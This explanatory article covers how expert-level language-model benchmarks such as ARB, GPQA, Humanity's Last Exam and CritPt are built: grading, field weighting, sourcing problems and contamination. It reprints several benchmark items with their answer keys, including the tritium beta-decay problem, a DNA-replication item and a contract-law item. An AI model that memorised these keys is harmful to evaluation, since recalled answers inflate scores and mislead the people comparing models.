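# Designing a multi-domain benchmark of expert-level reasoning problems for language models

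## What a multi-domain expert benchmark is and why one was built

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare how many problems different models get right. A multi-domain expert benchmark takes its problems from several academic or professional fields, and a person would need the training of a graduate student or a professional in the field to solve them. An early example is the Advanced Reasoning Benchmark (ARB), which Sawada, Paleka and colleagues assembled from some 1,200 problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and law. They released it in July 2023 and presented it later that year at MATH-AI, a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

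An item is a problem together with its reference answer, or answer key. A grader, which can be a short program, a second model or a person, compares the model's response with the key. Accuracy is the share of items that the grader marks correct, so a model with 300 right answers out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 30%. Whether 30% is a good score depends on the question format, because blind guessing scores about 25% on questions with four options and close to zero on questions with numerical answers.

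### One item, from problem to mark

Sawada and colleagues chose a problem about beta decay for their conference slides. In a classical model of the tritium atom, a single electron orbits a nucleus of charge +1. The nucleus suddenly emits a negatron (an ordinary electron created in the decay), and its charge rises to +2. The emitted electron escapes so fast that the solver can ignore it. The task is to find the ratio of the orbiting electron's energy after the emission to its energy before, where an electron at rest infinitely far away has zero energy.

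The solution takes a few lines. Let r be the radius of the orbit, and let the electron's potential energy be −k/r when the nucleus has charge +1, where k is a constant.

- Before the emission, the electrical attraction k/r² keeps the electron on its circle, so k/r² = mv²/r. The kinetic energy ½mv² is therefore k/2r, and the total is k/2r − k/r = −k/2r.
- Just after it, the electron has had no time to move or to change speed. The kinetic energy is still k/2r. The charge of the nucleus has doubled, which doubles the potential energy to −2k/r, and the total is k/2r − 2k/r = −3k/2r.
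- The ratio of −3k/2r to −k/2r is 3.

The problem requires no facts beyond first-year physics. Any difficulty lies in noticing that a familiar shortcut doesn't apply. The total energy of a circular orbit is half the potential energy, but with the new nucleus, the electron is moving too slowly for a circular orbit of radius r around a charge of +2. A solver who applies the rule anyway gets −k/r for the total energy and an incorrect ratio of 2.

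Researchers pose a problem to a language model by writing it into a prompt, the text that the model continues. Sawada and colleagues wrote prompts that give the model the role of a top graduate student taking a qualifying exam. After stating the problem, they instruct the model to think step by step, justify its work, and put the final answer at the end, after "ANSWER:". A script then extracts the text after that marker. It accepts numerical answers within 1% of the answer key, so on the beta-decay problem, 3 or 2.98 would pass and 2 would fail.

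If the script finds no marker, the response counts as wrong, even if the physics is good. On the law items, gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, gave no answer the script could read about a quarter of the time, in some cases because it refused to answer or did not choose a single option. Its accuracy in law therefore partly measures how well it follows formatting instructions.

The usual procedure three years earlier was cruder. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) showed GPT-3 up to five solved examples, then a new question, then the word "Answer" and a colon. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and counted the most probable letter as its answer. The model wrote out no reasoning. This method takes little computation and always yields an answer, but it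 works only for multiple-choice questions.

### Why general exams had stopped being enough

The benchmark that Hendrycks and his co-authors built this way, MMLU, became the standard general exam for language models. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. It was hard for language models in 2020, when the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% and the smaller versions scored near the 25% expected from guessing. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based on the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile of the original exams and on educated guesses where no such scores existed. They thought the test "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost".

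It lasted about two and a half years. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a little over three points below the expert estimate. GPT-4 also did well on exams written for people. On a simulated version of the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass before they practise, it scored around the top 10% of test-takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%.

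A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the attainable maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, came out in April 2018, and within a year or so models did so well on it that researchers replaced it with a harder version, SuperGLUE, which lasted about as long. As a rough threshold, Sawada and colleagues wrote in the ARB paper that a benchmark is of no use for tracking progress when many models score over 95% on it.

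MMLU was not yet saturated by that threshold in July 2023, and the case for a harder test rested on the trend. Forecasts of benchmark scores had tended to underestimate the rate of progress, so anyone who waited for MMLU to saturate before building a replacement would finish too late. Scores on MMLU had indeed passed 90% by the time the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI made their own case for a harder exam in a paper discussed below.

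The second reason, which shaped ARB's content, was that GPT-4's results were very uneven. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, which had done so well on the bar exam, scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for high-school students, and landed below the 5th percentile on the competitive programming site Codeforces. GPT-3 had a similar weakness. Nine of the ten MMLU subjects on which it did worst were scientific or mathematical subjects heavy in calculation. A new benchmark could therefore leave models plenty of room for improvement by concentrating on long derivations and requiring them to produce their own answers. For this reason, ARB's hardest problems are in mathematics and physics, and the models of 2023 scored far below 50% on them.

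### Five considerations, and where they conflict

Sawada and colleagues list five things that a benchmark builder has to weigh, including difficulty, usefulness and ease of evaluation. Most of the tasks should be too hard for current models. The skills tested should correlate with skills that are generally useful to people. Developers should be able to compare models easily, and the scores should be interpretable.

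Another problem is contamination, the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated score overstates what the model can do, because the model may be recalling an answer. OpenAI found that portions of BIG-bench, another large benchmark, were in GPT-4's training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results. It also found that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam problems in training, so it ran each exam again without those problems and reported the lower of the two scores.

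The last consideration is whether benchmark scores reflect a model's general capabilities. A model trained on material much like the benchmark may do well on it and still fail on new problems of the same difficulty. Conversely, problems that are pathological or designed to trick models make a model look weaker than it is.

The five do not include breadth, which is odd for a test that spans law and physics. ARB does explain in an appendix that it added law and the MCAT, the US medical-school admission test, to make the evaluation more comprehensive. The later *R-Bench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties of an ideal reasoning test and puts comprehensiveness first, ahead of difficulty, the use of images and the use of more than one language. It argues that a comparison based only on mathematics problems may be biased.

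No benchmark can have all of these qualities at once, and the sharpest conflict is between difficulty and ease of evaluation. Much of graduate mathematics consists of proofs, but a script can't grade a proof written in ordinary prose by comparing a final answer with a key. For ARB, Sawada and colleagues had to read and mark every proof themselves. Formulas are also hard to grade automatically because the same formula can be written in many ways. For example, sin 2x and 2 sin x cos x are equal, but a program that compares text will treat them as different. For this reason, they generally kept algebraic expressions out of the short-answer items. Multiple-choice questions avoid these problems, and they say they included so many because they are easy to grade. Proofs, on which they expected models to do worst, are the rarest type of problem in the dataset, with 19 items compared with 973 multiple-choice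 items.

Other builders faced the same choice, and most excluded more kinds of question. Hendrycks and colleagues used multiple choice for MMLU because free text is hard to evaluate. Guo and colleagues excluded proofs because automated methods could not verify them, and turned every remaining question into a choice among six options. The contributors' rules for Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark, prohibit open-ended questions. All these tests therefore measure only the part of expert work that ends in a short answer someone can check, which leaves out much of what experts do. But the purpose of a benchmark is to compare models, and very few would be compared if marking were so laborious that only the test's own builders would do it.

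Making a benchmark difficult can also conflict with making it measure general capabilities. The quickest way to make a test hard is to try each candidate problem on current models and keep only the ones they fail. This guarantees low scores at first, but those scores partly reflect the particular weaknesses of the models used for filtering. ARB instead uses problems that were already difficult, taken from exams and problem books meant for people in the field. The drawback is that published books can end up in training data.

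### The tests that followed

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) came out later in 2023 with 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the field score 65% on it, while skilled outsiders with free use of the web score only 34%. In January 2025, Phan, Gatti and colleagues released *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a 2,500-question test designed to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". That phrase was gone when *Nature* published the work in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors. *SuperGPQA* (2025) followed in February 2025 and aimed for broad coverage, with 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate disciplines, many of which earlier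 tests had ignored. R-Bench, released in May 2025, has 1,094 text questions in 108 subjects, each in both English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues collected them from the exams, textbooks and homework of courses at Tsinghua University.

As of late 2026, AI models have performed at gold-medal level in the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest, and have assisted in formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these results with the failures of frontier models on tasks that most people find easy. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two strongest, met the research group Epoch AI's standard for employees on the group's own work tasks.

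## Choosing the fields and weighting them

ARB covers five fields very unequally. Law supplies more than half of the items, while mathematics and physics, which its builders cared about most, supply less than a fifth. Computing an overall score requires choosing how much weight to give each field, and that choice can move the same model's score from one side of 50% to the other.

### What ARB contains

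Sawada and colleagues chose mathematics and physics for difficulty. They added law and the MCAT for breadth, citing SuperGLUE as a precedent for broad tests, although other researchers had already tested recent models on legal exams. They also argued that applying law takes logical reasoning as well as knowledge of the rules, and that a model that understands law better would be more useful to people.

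The table gives the composition in July 2023 and in the version for the NeurIPS workshop later that year.

| Part of ARB | Items, July 2023 | Share | Items, workshop version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 105 | 9% | 140 |
| Physics | 129 | 11% | 195 |
| Law | 627 | 52% | 627 |
| MCAT, science | 181 | 15% | 181 |
| MCAT, reading | 165 | 14% | 165 |
| Total | 1,207 | | 1,308 |

Sawada and colleagues added 101 mathematics and physics problems for the workshop, all with numerical or symbolic answers. The second column of counts includes these additions, which is why the conference slides give a total of 1,300 problems, a quarter of them in mathematics and physics.

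ARB has no biology or chemistry section. It covers both subjects only through its MCAT science items, which also cover physics and psychology, and the published counts don't separate the subjects. These items are also easier than the rest of the benchmark would suggest, and ARB's documentation labels them "college science". In one item, a biologist replaces the thymine in a DNA double helix with radioactive thymine and lets the DNA replicate once. Each of the two new helices keeps one of the original strands, so both are radioactive. GPT-4 stated this fact about the strands correctly but chose the option in which only one helix is radioactive. Despite that error, the item requires only introductory biology. An ARB score is therefore poor evidence of a model's ability in graduate-level biology or chemistry.

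The 165 reading items test passage comprehension and belong to none of the five named fields. They outnumber the mathematics items.

### How the weights move the score

Sawada and colleagues found that the models of 2023 did well on multiple choice and badly on problems with numerical or symbolic answers. A hypothetical model with this pattern might answer 80% of the law and MCAT items correctly and 10% of the mathematics and physics items.

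One way to get a single score is the item average, which pools all the items, so that a field counts in proportion to its size. The other is the field average, the mean of the separate field accuracies, in which every field counts equally. If field f has n_f items and the model's accuracy on it is a_f, and there are N items and F fields in all, then

- item average = Σ (n_f / N) × a_f
- field average = (1 / F) × Σ a_f

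In the July version, the model gets 0.8 × 973 + 0.1 × 234 ≈ 802 of the 1,207 items right, for an item average of about 66%. Its field average over mathematics, physics, law and the MCAT is (10 + 10 + 80 + 80) / 4 = 45%.

Both calculations are correct, but they give mathematics and physics a different combined weight, w, which is 19% in the item average and 50% in the field average. The score is 80 − 70w, so it falls below 50 when w exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

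The field average also depends on what counts as a field. It is 52% over the five fields in ARB's description, if biology and chemistry are each assigned an accuracy of 80%, and also 52% if MCAT reading and MCAT science are treated as separate fields. The item average is no more stable, because the extra items in the workshop version lower it to 62% even with the same accuracies.

There is no strong reason to prefer either average for ARB. The item average would make sense if the proportions of items matched something outside the test, such as how often people bring each kind of problem to a model, but ARB's proportions largely reflect how easy multiple-choice questions are to grade. The field average doesn't depend on those proportions, but it gives each mathematics item six times the weight of a law item, so a few lucky or unlucky answers in a small field matter more. It is safer to publish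 the field scores separately and, if a headline number is wanted, to fix its weights before running any model.

*SuperGPQA* reports average scores over all items, over its 285 narrow subjects, over 72 broader fields and over 13 disciplines. The order of two models from the original comparison depends on which average is used.

| Accuracy averaged over | o3-mini (high setting) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
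|---|---|---|
| 26,529 items | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 285 subjects | 54.9% | 51.4% |
| 72 fields | 52.1% | 51.2% |
| 13 disciplines | 48.3% | 53.2% |

OpenAI's o3-mini leads by seven points if every item counts equally, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads by almost five points if every discipline counts equally. In each case, only the leader scores above 50%. Science, engineering and medicine make up 77% of the items but only three of the 13 disciplines. o3-mini led Claude on science items, 61.7% to 45.0%, but trailed it on history items, 36.8% to 53.6%.

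This reversal is partly due to difficulty. SuperGPQA labels 43% of its science items as hard, but only three of its 674 history items. Averaging by discipline therefore gives easy items more weight, which favors Claude 3.5 Sonnet: it scored 59.0% on easy items and 30.0% on hard ones, while o3-mini scored 53.1% and 56.2%. Comparing fields would require items of similar difficulty in each, which SuperGPQA doesn't have.

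### Few fields or many

The imbalance in SuperGPQA was unplanned. Similar numbers of reference books were collected for all 285 subjects, but the scientific and technical books yielded more questions that passed the quality and difficulty checks. SuperGPQA presents the resulting distribution as suited to a test of complex reasoning. That is a reasonable defence of using the item average to measure technical reasoning, but a weaker defence of using it to represent all graduate study.

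Some fields also have more existing material than others. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra et al., 2026) surveyed work on reasoning models in 28 disciplines and scored each discipline's evaluation resources from 0 to 3, based on how many publications introduced specialised models or benchmarks. The physical sciences and engineering averaged 2.32, the life sciences 2.11, and the social sciences and humanities, which include law, 1.6. The scale is coarse, since any count above six earns the maximum, but the scores suggest that a benchmark built from existing datasets will be mostly technical.

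More fields also mean fewer items in each, unless the test grows. The standard error measures how far a score would typically vary with a different sample of similar items. For a model with accuracy p on n items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). R-Bench, by Guo and colleagues, has only about ten text questions per subject. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error for one subject is about 16 percentage points, so R-Bench can't show whether a model is better at one subject than at another. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 7 points or less for each subject in SuperGPQA, which has at least 50 items per subject, and 2 points for ARB's 627 law items.

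R-Bench covers many subjects, and Guo and colleagues balanced them when they selected questions. If every subject had the same number of items, averaging over items would give the same score as averaging over subjects. A broad, balanced test can therefore support an overall score that doesn't depend much on any one subject. A few large fields work better for learning where a model is weak.

In practice, breadth adds coverage of subjects that benchmark builders usually leave out. DeepSeek-R1, the best model in SuperGPQA's first results, scored 63.7% in science but 54.4% in agronomy and 52.5% in literature and the arts. A test limited to ARB's five fields would have missed both weaker results.

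A benchmark can cover 285 subjects without testing whether a model can combine them. Every item in these tests belongs to one subject, whereas designing a new material may require chemistry, solid-state physics and a cost estimate. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,598 multi-turn sessions that draw on one to four of 20 scientific domains. On problems with definite answers, six large models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on average in 38.7% of sessions with one domain, 28.1% with two and 27.1% with four. Nearly all of the drop therefore occurred between one and two domains. The sessions contain different questions, so some of the drop may come from harder questions rather than the need to combine fields. Still, averaging a model's chemistry and physics scores is no substitute for testing the two fields together.

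### Law as a test field

Unlike a physics problem, a law problem may have different answers in different jurisdictions. SuperGPQA therefore required annotators to name the country in any question that depended on its law, except where the rule was universally accepted. ARB's law section covers only American law, so its score is weak evidence of how a model would handle a contract under Swiss law.

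Law also changes. Sawada and colleagues took their 627 items from a 2007 book of bar exam practice questions, which they chose because, as far as they knew, its contents weren't online where a model could have trained on them. The book's age helps against contamination, but some of its answers may be out of date. The US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, for example, so a 2007 answer key on whether a state may ban abortion early in pregnancy would now be wrong, and a model that answered correctly under current law would be marked wrong. Builders of law tests need to date their items and have a lawyer recheck them, which is rarely necessary for mechanics problems.

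The third difficulty is that competent lawyers disagree, and so do judges on the same court. Bar-exam items limit the disagreement by fixing the facts and having test-takers choose the best of a few options, each of which pairs a verdict with a reason. In one ARB item, a woman and a car salesman sign a paper on 15 May agreeing that she will buy a particular Rolls-Royce if they can settle on a price by 1 June. On 20 May each posts the other a letter naming the same price, $150,000. Test-takers must decide whether there is a contract. One option says yes, because the two letters supplied the price missing from the signed paper. Another says yes, because when two identical offers cross, one of them counts as an acceptance. GPT-4 wrongly chose the second. Sawada and colleagues think it mistook the general statement in that option for a true rule of law. Under the usual doctrine, an acceptance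 has to respond to an offer, and neither letter responded to the other.

This format tests whether a solver can match a short scenario to the right rule, but not whether it could notice the legal issue without a list of options or argue the weaker side of a case. Two other benchmarks come closer to testing those skills. LegalBench, from 2023, has 162 tasks that legal professionals helped to design, and it divides legal reasoning into parts, such as spotting an issue, recalling a rule, applying it and interpreting a clause. Because most of the tasks are narrow, their answers are less open to dispute, and a low score points to a particular weakness. LEXam, from 2025, draws on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich, in German and English. It has multiple-choice questions and long open questions that require a full written analysis.

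The open questions in LEXam are closest to a lawyer's written work, and a grader can give credit for a well-argued minority view. However, someone has to decide what counts as well argued, usually with a rubric. Builders can also avoid disputes by generating problems whose answers follow by deduction from a fixed set of rules, but these problems leave out the uncertainty that makes law hard. For a test like ARB, which needs cheap and repeatable grading, bar-exam items are a defensible choice as long as the result is described narrowly, for example as accuracy on American bar-exam questions.

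### Does one general ability make extra fields redundant?

A more basic objection to this work on fields is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a mathematics score might already predict the law score. Epoch AI compared rankings of the same models on different benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks within a category and not much lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

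Factor analysis takes this further by asking how few hidden quantities could account for the correlations. In the simplest version, a model's score on benchmark j, after rescaling to a common mean and spread, is

z_j = λ_j g + u_j

where g is the model's general ability, λ_j (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and u_j is everything specific to that benchmark, including noise. The general factor then explains a share λ_j² of the variance in benchmark j. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis: they generate random data of the same size and keep only the factors that are larger than nearly all of those that arise by chance.

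Factor analyses of models' benchmark scores point to one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis, a test against random data, kept a single factor that explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark's loading on it was above 0.76. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70%, though up to three pass the test against random data. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor on a public Hugging Face leaderboard, plus some extra overlap between GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The overlap may come from the factual knowledge that both require.

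Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower figure for the largest component in its data, about half the variance. The percentages aren't directly comparable because Epoch AI used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that vary most. As *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains, this method mixes the noise of individual benchmarks with the ability they share, whereas factor analysis attributes only the shared variance to the factors. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores, since few models have results on every benchmark.

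The general factor therefore summarises most of the differences between models. But it makes a much weaker case for dropping fields than it seems to, for three reasons.

Correlations between fields depend partly on the choice of models. Newer and larger models are better at almost everything, so a sample that runs from weak old models to strong new ones will show high correlations whatever the benchmarks measure. If mathematics and law skills were unrelated among models of the same year, but a yearly rise in both accounted for four-fifths of the variance in each, their correlation over the whole sample would be 0.8. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own correlations, some of which involve a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. People who use a benchmark usually want to compare models from the same year, and among those models the general factor is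 likely to explain less.

Correlations between fields also don't reflect how high the scores are. If three models score 60%, 70% and 80% in law and 6%, 8% and 10% in mathematics, the correlation is perfect, even though the models solve most of the law problems and few of the mathematics problems. Someone who only wanted to rank the models could drop one of the fields, but measuring what they can do would require both, and the fields would still have to be weighted.

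The benchmarks behind these analyses are mostly technical. The twelve with the largest weights in Epoch AI's main component include tests of mathematics, programming and science, but no law test. High correlations between mathematics and coding scores are therefore weak grounds for leaving out law.

The variation left after removing the general factor is small but not random. In Epoch AI's data, the second component separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models that are good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models at one end are all versions of Claude and the five at the other are all from OpenAI, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the title. The component is only borderline significant, but Epoch AI takes it as a bit of evidence that general ability depends partly on developers' choices. In its account, developers work on many skills at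 once because customers want them all, and a skill that gets less attention falls behind. If that is right, the correlation between two fields could weaken whenever a developer changes its priorities.

Epoch AI has since measured such differences directly. Its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, predicts the score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D as 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where α describes how steeply scores rise with capability. *Domain-specific ECI* keeps D and α fixed and re-estimates C from only the mathematics benchmarks or only the software benchmarks. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Because of the scaling, these indices can't show whether models have improved faster in mathematics than in software, but they can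 show that one model is lopsided compared with others.

Claude models are lopsided in this sense. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that they scored above their general index in software across most generations, and below it in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored within one point of their general index.

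There is no law index of this kind, but SuperGPQA allows a rough check with items in a single format. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini at its high setting scored 63.7% and 61.7% in science, but 65.2% and 45.7% in law. Their science scores alone would not have predicted the gap in law.

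## Getting problems from experts and keeping them out of training data

Few people can write expert-level problems. Some benchmark builders copy problems from exams and books. Others ask experts to write new ones in return for money or credit, or have researchers turn their own unpublished work into problems. Copying takes little effort, and the solutions come with the problems, but a model may have trained on the same pages. A model is less likely to have trained on new problems, at least until someone publishes them, but writing them takes far more expert time.

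### Copying from exams and books

Sawada and colleagues took ARB's items from existing material.

| Part of ARB | Source |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, contests | *Putnam and Beyond* (2017) and a 2018 collection of undergraduate competitions from Taras Shevchenko National University of Kyiv |
| Mathematics, university | *Berkeley Problems in Mathematics* (2008) and Harvard's PhD qualifying exam of fall 2021 |
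| Physics | *Major American Universities PhD Qualifying Questions and Solutions*, a series of problem books |
| MCAT | A McGraw-Hill book of three practice tests (2017) |
| Law | Barbri's practice questions for the multistate bar exam (2007) |

They chose problems that a solver could understand without the rest of the book. For each one they stored the statement, the worked solution and the final answer separately, along with any figure. They included the Harvard exam because it covers topics that other collections rarely cover, such as algebraic topology. They left out high-school contest problems, which other well-known benchmarks already contained.

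Published problems save writing time, and because university examiners wrote many of them to test real students, the intended level is clear. The books also supply full solutions. ARB used GPT-4 to turn such solutions into marking schemes for partial credit, which wouldn't have been possible with only final answers. Readers have had years to find mistakes in the older books, although the answer keys may still contain errors.

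Copyright is the obvious difficulty. Sawada and colleagues rely on fair use, a doctrine in section 107 of the US Copyright Act that permits some copying without the owner's consent. They follow the argument Hendrycks and colleagues made for an earlier dataset of mathematics problems. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Sawada and colleagues quote the language on purpose and market effect.

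The purpose of a free research dataset favors fair use, but the amount copied is harder to defend. All 346 MCAT items in ARB come from one McGraw-Hill book. A full MCAT has 230 questions, so the book's three tests should contain about 690, and ARB would include about half of them. A student could study from those items instead of buying the book. Few students are likely to have done so, but the fair-use argument is weaker for this book than for an exam that Harvard's mathematics department posted on its website.

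Sawada and colleagues released ARB under CC BY 4.0, a licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute a work if they credit it. They could license only the rights they held, so anyone who reuses the problems copied from other sources needs their own fair-use argument. The licence also works against ARB's efforts to keep its problems off the open web, because it lets users repost them.

### Asking experts for new problems

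To get new science questions that people couldn't answer simply by searching the web, GPQA hired contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork who had a PhD in the relevant field or were studying for one. They wrote four-option questions and explained the answers. Another expert in the same field then tried each question and commented on it, the writer revised it once, and a second expert tried the new version. Three skilled people from other fields also attempted each question (see "Setting the difficulty").

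The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. A rough budget for each question is two hours, with 30 minutes to write it, 15 minutes for each of the two expert checks and 20 minutes for each of the three outsiders. Excluding the lead researcher's salary, the whole project cost about $120,000, or about $270 for each of the 448 questions in the main set.

Writers earned bonuses when the experts answered their questions correctly and when the outsiders failed. This gave them a reason to write questions that were clear as well as difficult, since the experts would also get ambiguous questions wrong. The outsiders earned bonuses for correct answers and spent more than 35 minutes per question on average, well above the approximate time allotted.

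People with the deepest expertise are hard to recruit with money, however, because they usually have good jobs already and aren't looking for extra income. Organizers who need them have to appeal to their interest in the project.

Phan and colleagues relied more on authorship credit to attract questions for Humanity's Last Exam. Their open call offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. At most 550 of the 2,500 public questions won money, so the reward for most of them was authorship.

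A question went through four stages:

1. The contributor submitted the question, a short answer or a set of at least five options, a detailed solution, and their own name and affiliation. The question had to be original or a non-trivial synthesis of published work, and unpublished research was welcome.
2. Several leading models attempted it, and it went forward only if they failed.
3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field scored it from 0 to 5 and suggested changes.
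4. The organisers, with reviewers who had done well at the previous stage, chose the final set from the best-rated questions.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* shows in a flow chart that more than 70,000 attempts led to about 13,000 submissions, then 6,000 candidates and finally 2,500 public questions, plus a private set.

The review was broad but shallow. The instructions gave an estimate of three to five minutes per question, and reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take longer than five. They mainly checked whether a question was precise, original and closed-ended. Because laws change, reviewers also had to make sure that legal questions specified a date, for example "as of 2024".

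Phan and colleagues recognised that this left errors in the set. After the release they offered a bounty for reports of serious mistakes and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full. When a student disagreed with the answer key, the organisers discussed the case with the student and the question's author until they agreed.

Shallow review is especially risky when questions qualify only if models get them wrong. If a contributor makes a mistake in the answer key, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and the question advances. A contributor who wants authorship or a prize has little reason to look for such mistakes. GPQA gave writers a better incentive by tying their bonuses to whether other experts reached the same answer.

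### Problems from researchers' own work

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses problems from current physics research. More than 50 physicists at about 30 institutions wrote 71 "challenges", each at roughly the level of a first exercise for a junior graduate student joining a research project. Most challenges relate to the physicists' own publications, but those publications don't contain the answers.

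The writers created most of the problems by changing the conditions of a published result, applying a known method to a particular system, or asking for an intermediate step that a paper had skipped. Some problems came from failed attempts and tedious calculations that physicists rarely write up. A model can't look up the answers to these problems, although everything needed to solve them is public.

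The only challenge with a published solution concerns a quantum computer that stores two logical qubits in four physical ones to detect errors. After each two-qubit gate, an error occurs with probability p and is equally likely to be any of 15 kinds. In a preliminary exercise, the solver must find the fidelity with which a circuit of two such gates prepares its intended state. The gates act on separate pairs of qubits and leave each pair in an entangled state that three of the 15 errors don't affect. Each gate therefore corrupts its pair's state with probability 12p/15, and the fidelity is (1 − 12p/15)².

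The challenge itself has five gates, and the solver must discard every run in which a measurement reveals an error. The answer is 1 minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in p, with coefficients such as 253952/50625. Zhu and colleagues favoured unwieldy answers because elegant results in physics often take familiar values such as 0, 1/2 or π, which a model could guess.

A challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work on average. Each physicist first spent at least an hour learning about language models and the benchmark's criteria, then wrote a problem with a solution that was often more detailed than a journal paper. The physicist and the project's coordinators revised the challenge together, usually three or more times and up to ten times in the hardest cases. Researchers in closely related areas reviewed the result, other physicists checked the algebra, and a science writer edited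 the text.

Pan, Berg and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *CMT-Benchmark* for a single branch of physics, condensed matter theory. An international panel of postdocs and professors wrote 50 original problems that they would expect members of their own research groups to solve. Each problem came with a written explanation so that other panel members could check it.

The panel worked in a shared spreadsheet connected to GPT-4o and three versions of Google's Gemini. Writers could run a draft on the models, immediately see how the program graded the answers, and change the problem. This helped them find ambiguous wording and formatting issues, and make the problems harder. Once all four models had failed a problem, another panel member reviewed it. Zhu and colleagues also studied models' responses while revising, but they avoided choosing problems because of one model's particular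 behaviour.

### What the extra work buys

| Benchmark | Items | Source | Reported cost or effort | Worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARB | 1,207 at first | Exams and books | None reported | From the source |
| GPQA | 448 | Paid contractors | About $120,000 | By the writer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 public | Open call | $500,000 in prizes | By the contributor |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | Expert panel | Hours per problem | By the author |
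| CritPt | 71 | Physicists' own research | More than 40 hours per challenge | By the physicist |

At GPQA's rate of pay, 40 hours of work would cost about $4,000, roughly 15 times as much as a GPQA question. Developing CritPt's 71 problems took at least 2,840 hours. The first round of review for Humanity's Last Exam took between 650 and 3,250 hours, if each of the 13,000 submissions had one to three reviews of three to five minutes. Developing CritPt's problems may therefore have taken about as much time as screening the submissions to Humanity's Last Exam.

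Most of CritPt's extra time went into making its problems original and checking them. Copied problems can't be original, but they need less checking. An examiner has already checked a published exam problem, whereas only one person in the world may have worked out a new research problem. Few others are qualified to check it, and they may need days to do so. A large open call can't easily supply that much checking.

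The cost also limits the benchmark's size. With 70 items and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 1 point for 2,500 items. CritPt can show that a model has gone from solving a tenth of the challenges to half, but it can't separate two models that are a few points apart. A builder who wants to compare models across many fields can't afford CritPt's method in all of them. GPQA's scheme suits that purpose better, because it gets independent solutions from other experts for a few hundred dollars a question.

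### How ARB tried to prevent contamination

Test items can enter a model's training data in several ways. Developers train on text gathered by crawlers, programs that automatically download web pages. These may collect an item's original source, the benchmark's own files, or a copy posted in a forum. Developers also train on books, and some have trained directly on benchmark datasets.

To keep ARB out of training data, Sawada and colleagues put it behind an API instead of publishing it on Hugging Face or GitHub, where datasets usually appear. A user's program requests problems through the API one part at a time, which an ordinary crawler wouldn't do because it only follows links between pages. The researchers had also considered canary text, a distinctive string that developers can search for when they want to exclude a benchmark from their training data. But canary text works only if developers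 look for it, and the researchers concluded that shutting out crawlers was the only way to protect the dataset.

The interface gave ARB's files some protection, but the problems could still enter training data by other routes. Harvard's exam was already online with its solutions, and developers could train on the physics and mathematics books. ARB's licence allowed anyone who downloaded it to repost it. The ARB paper, which is on the open web, prints five complete items with their answers. Sawada and colleagues accept that contamination remains possible and note that some developers may have trained on the MCAT book, even though it isn't free in most countries.

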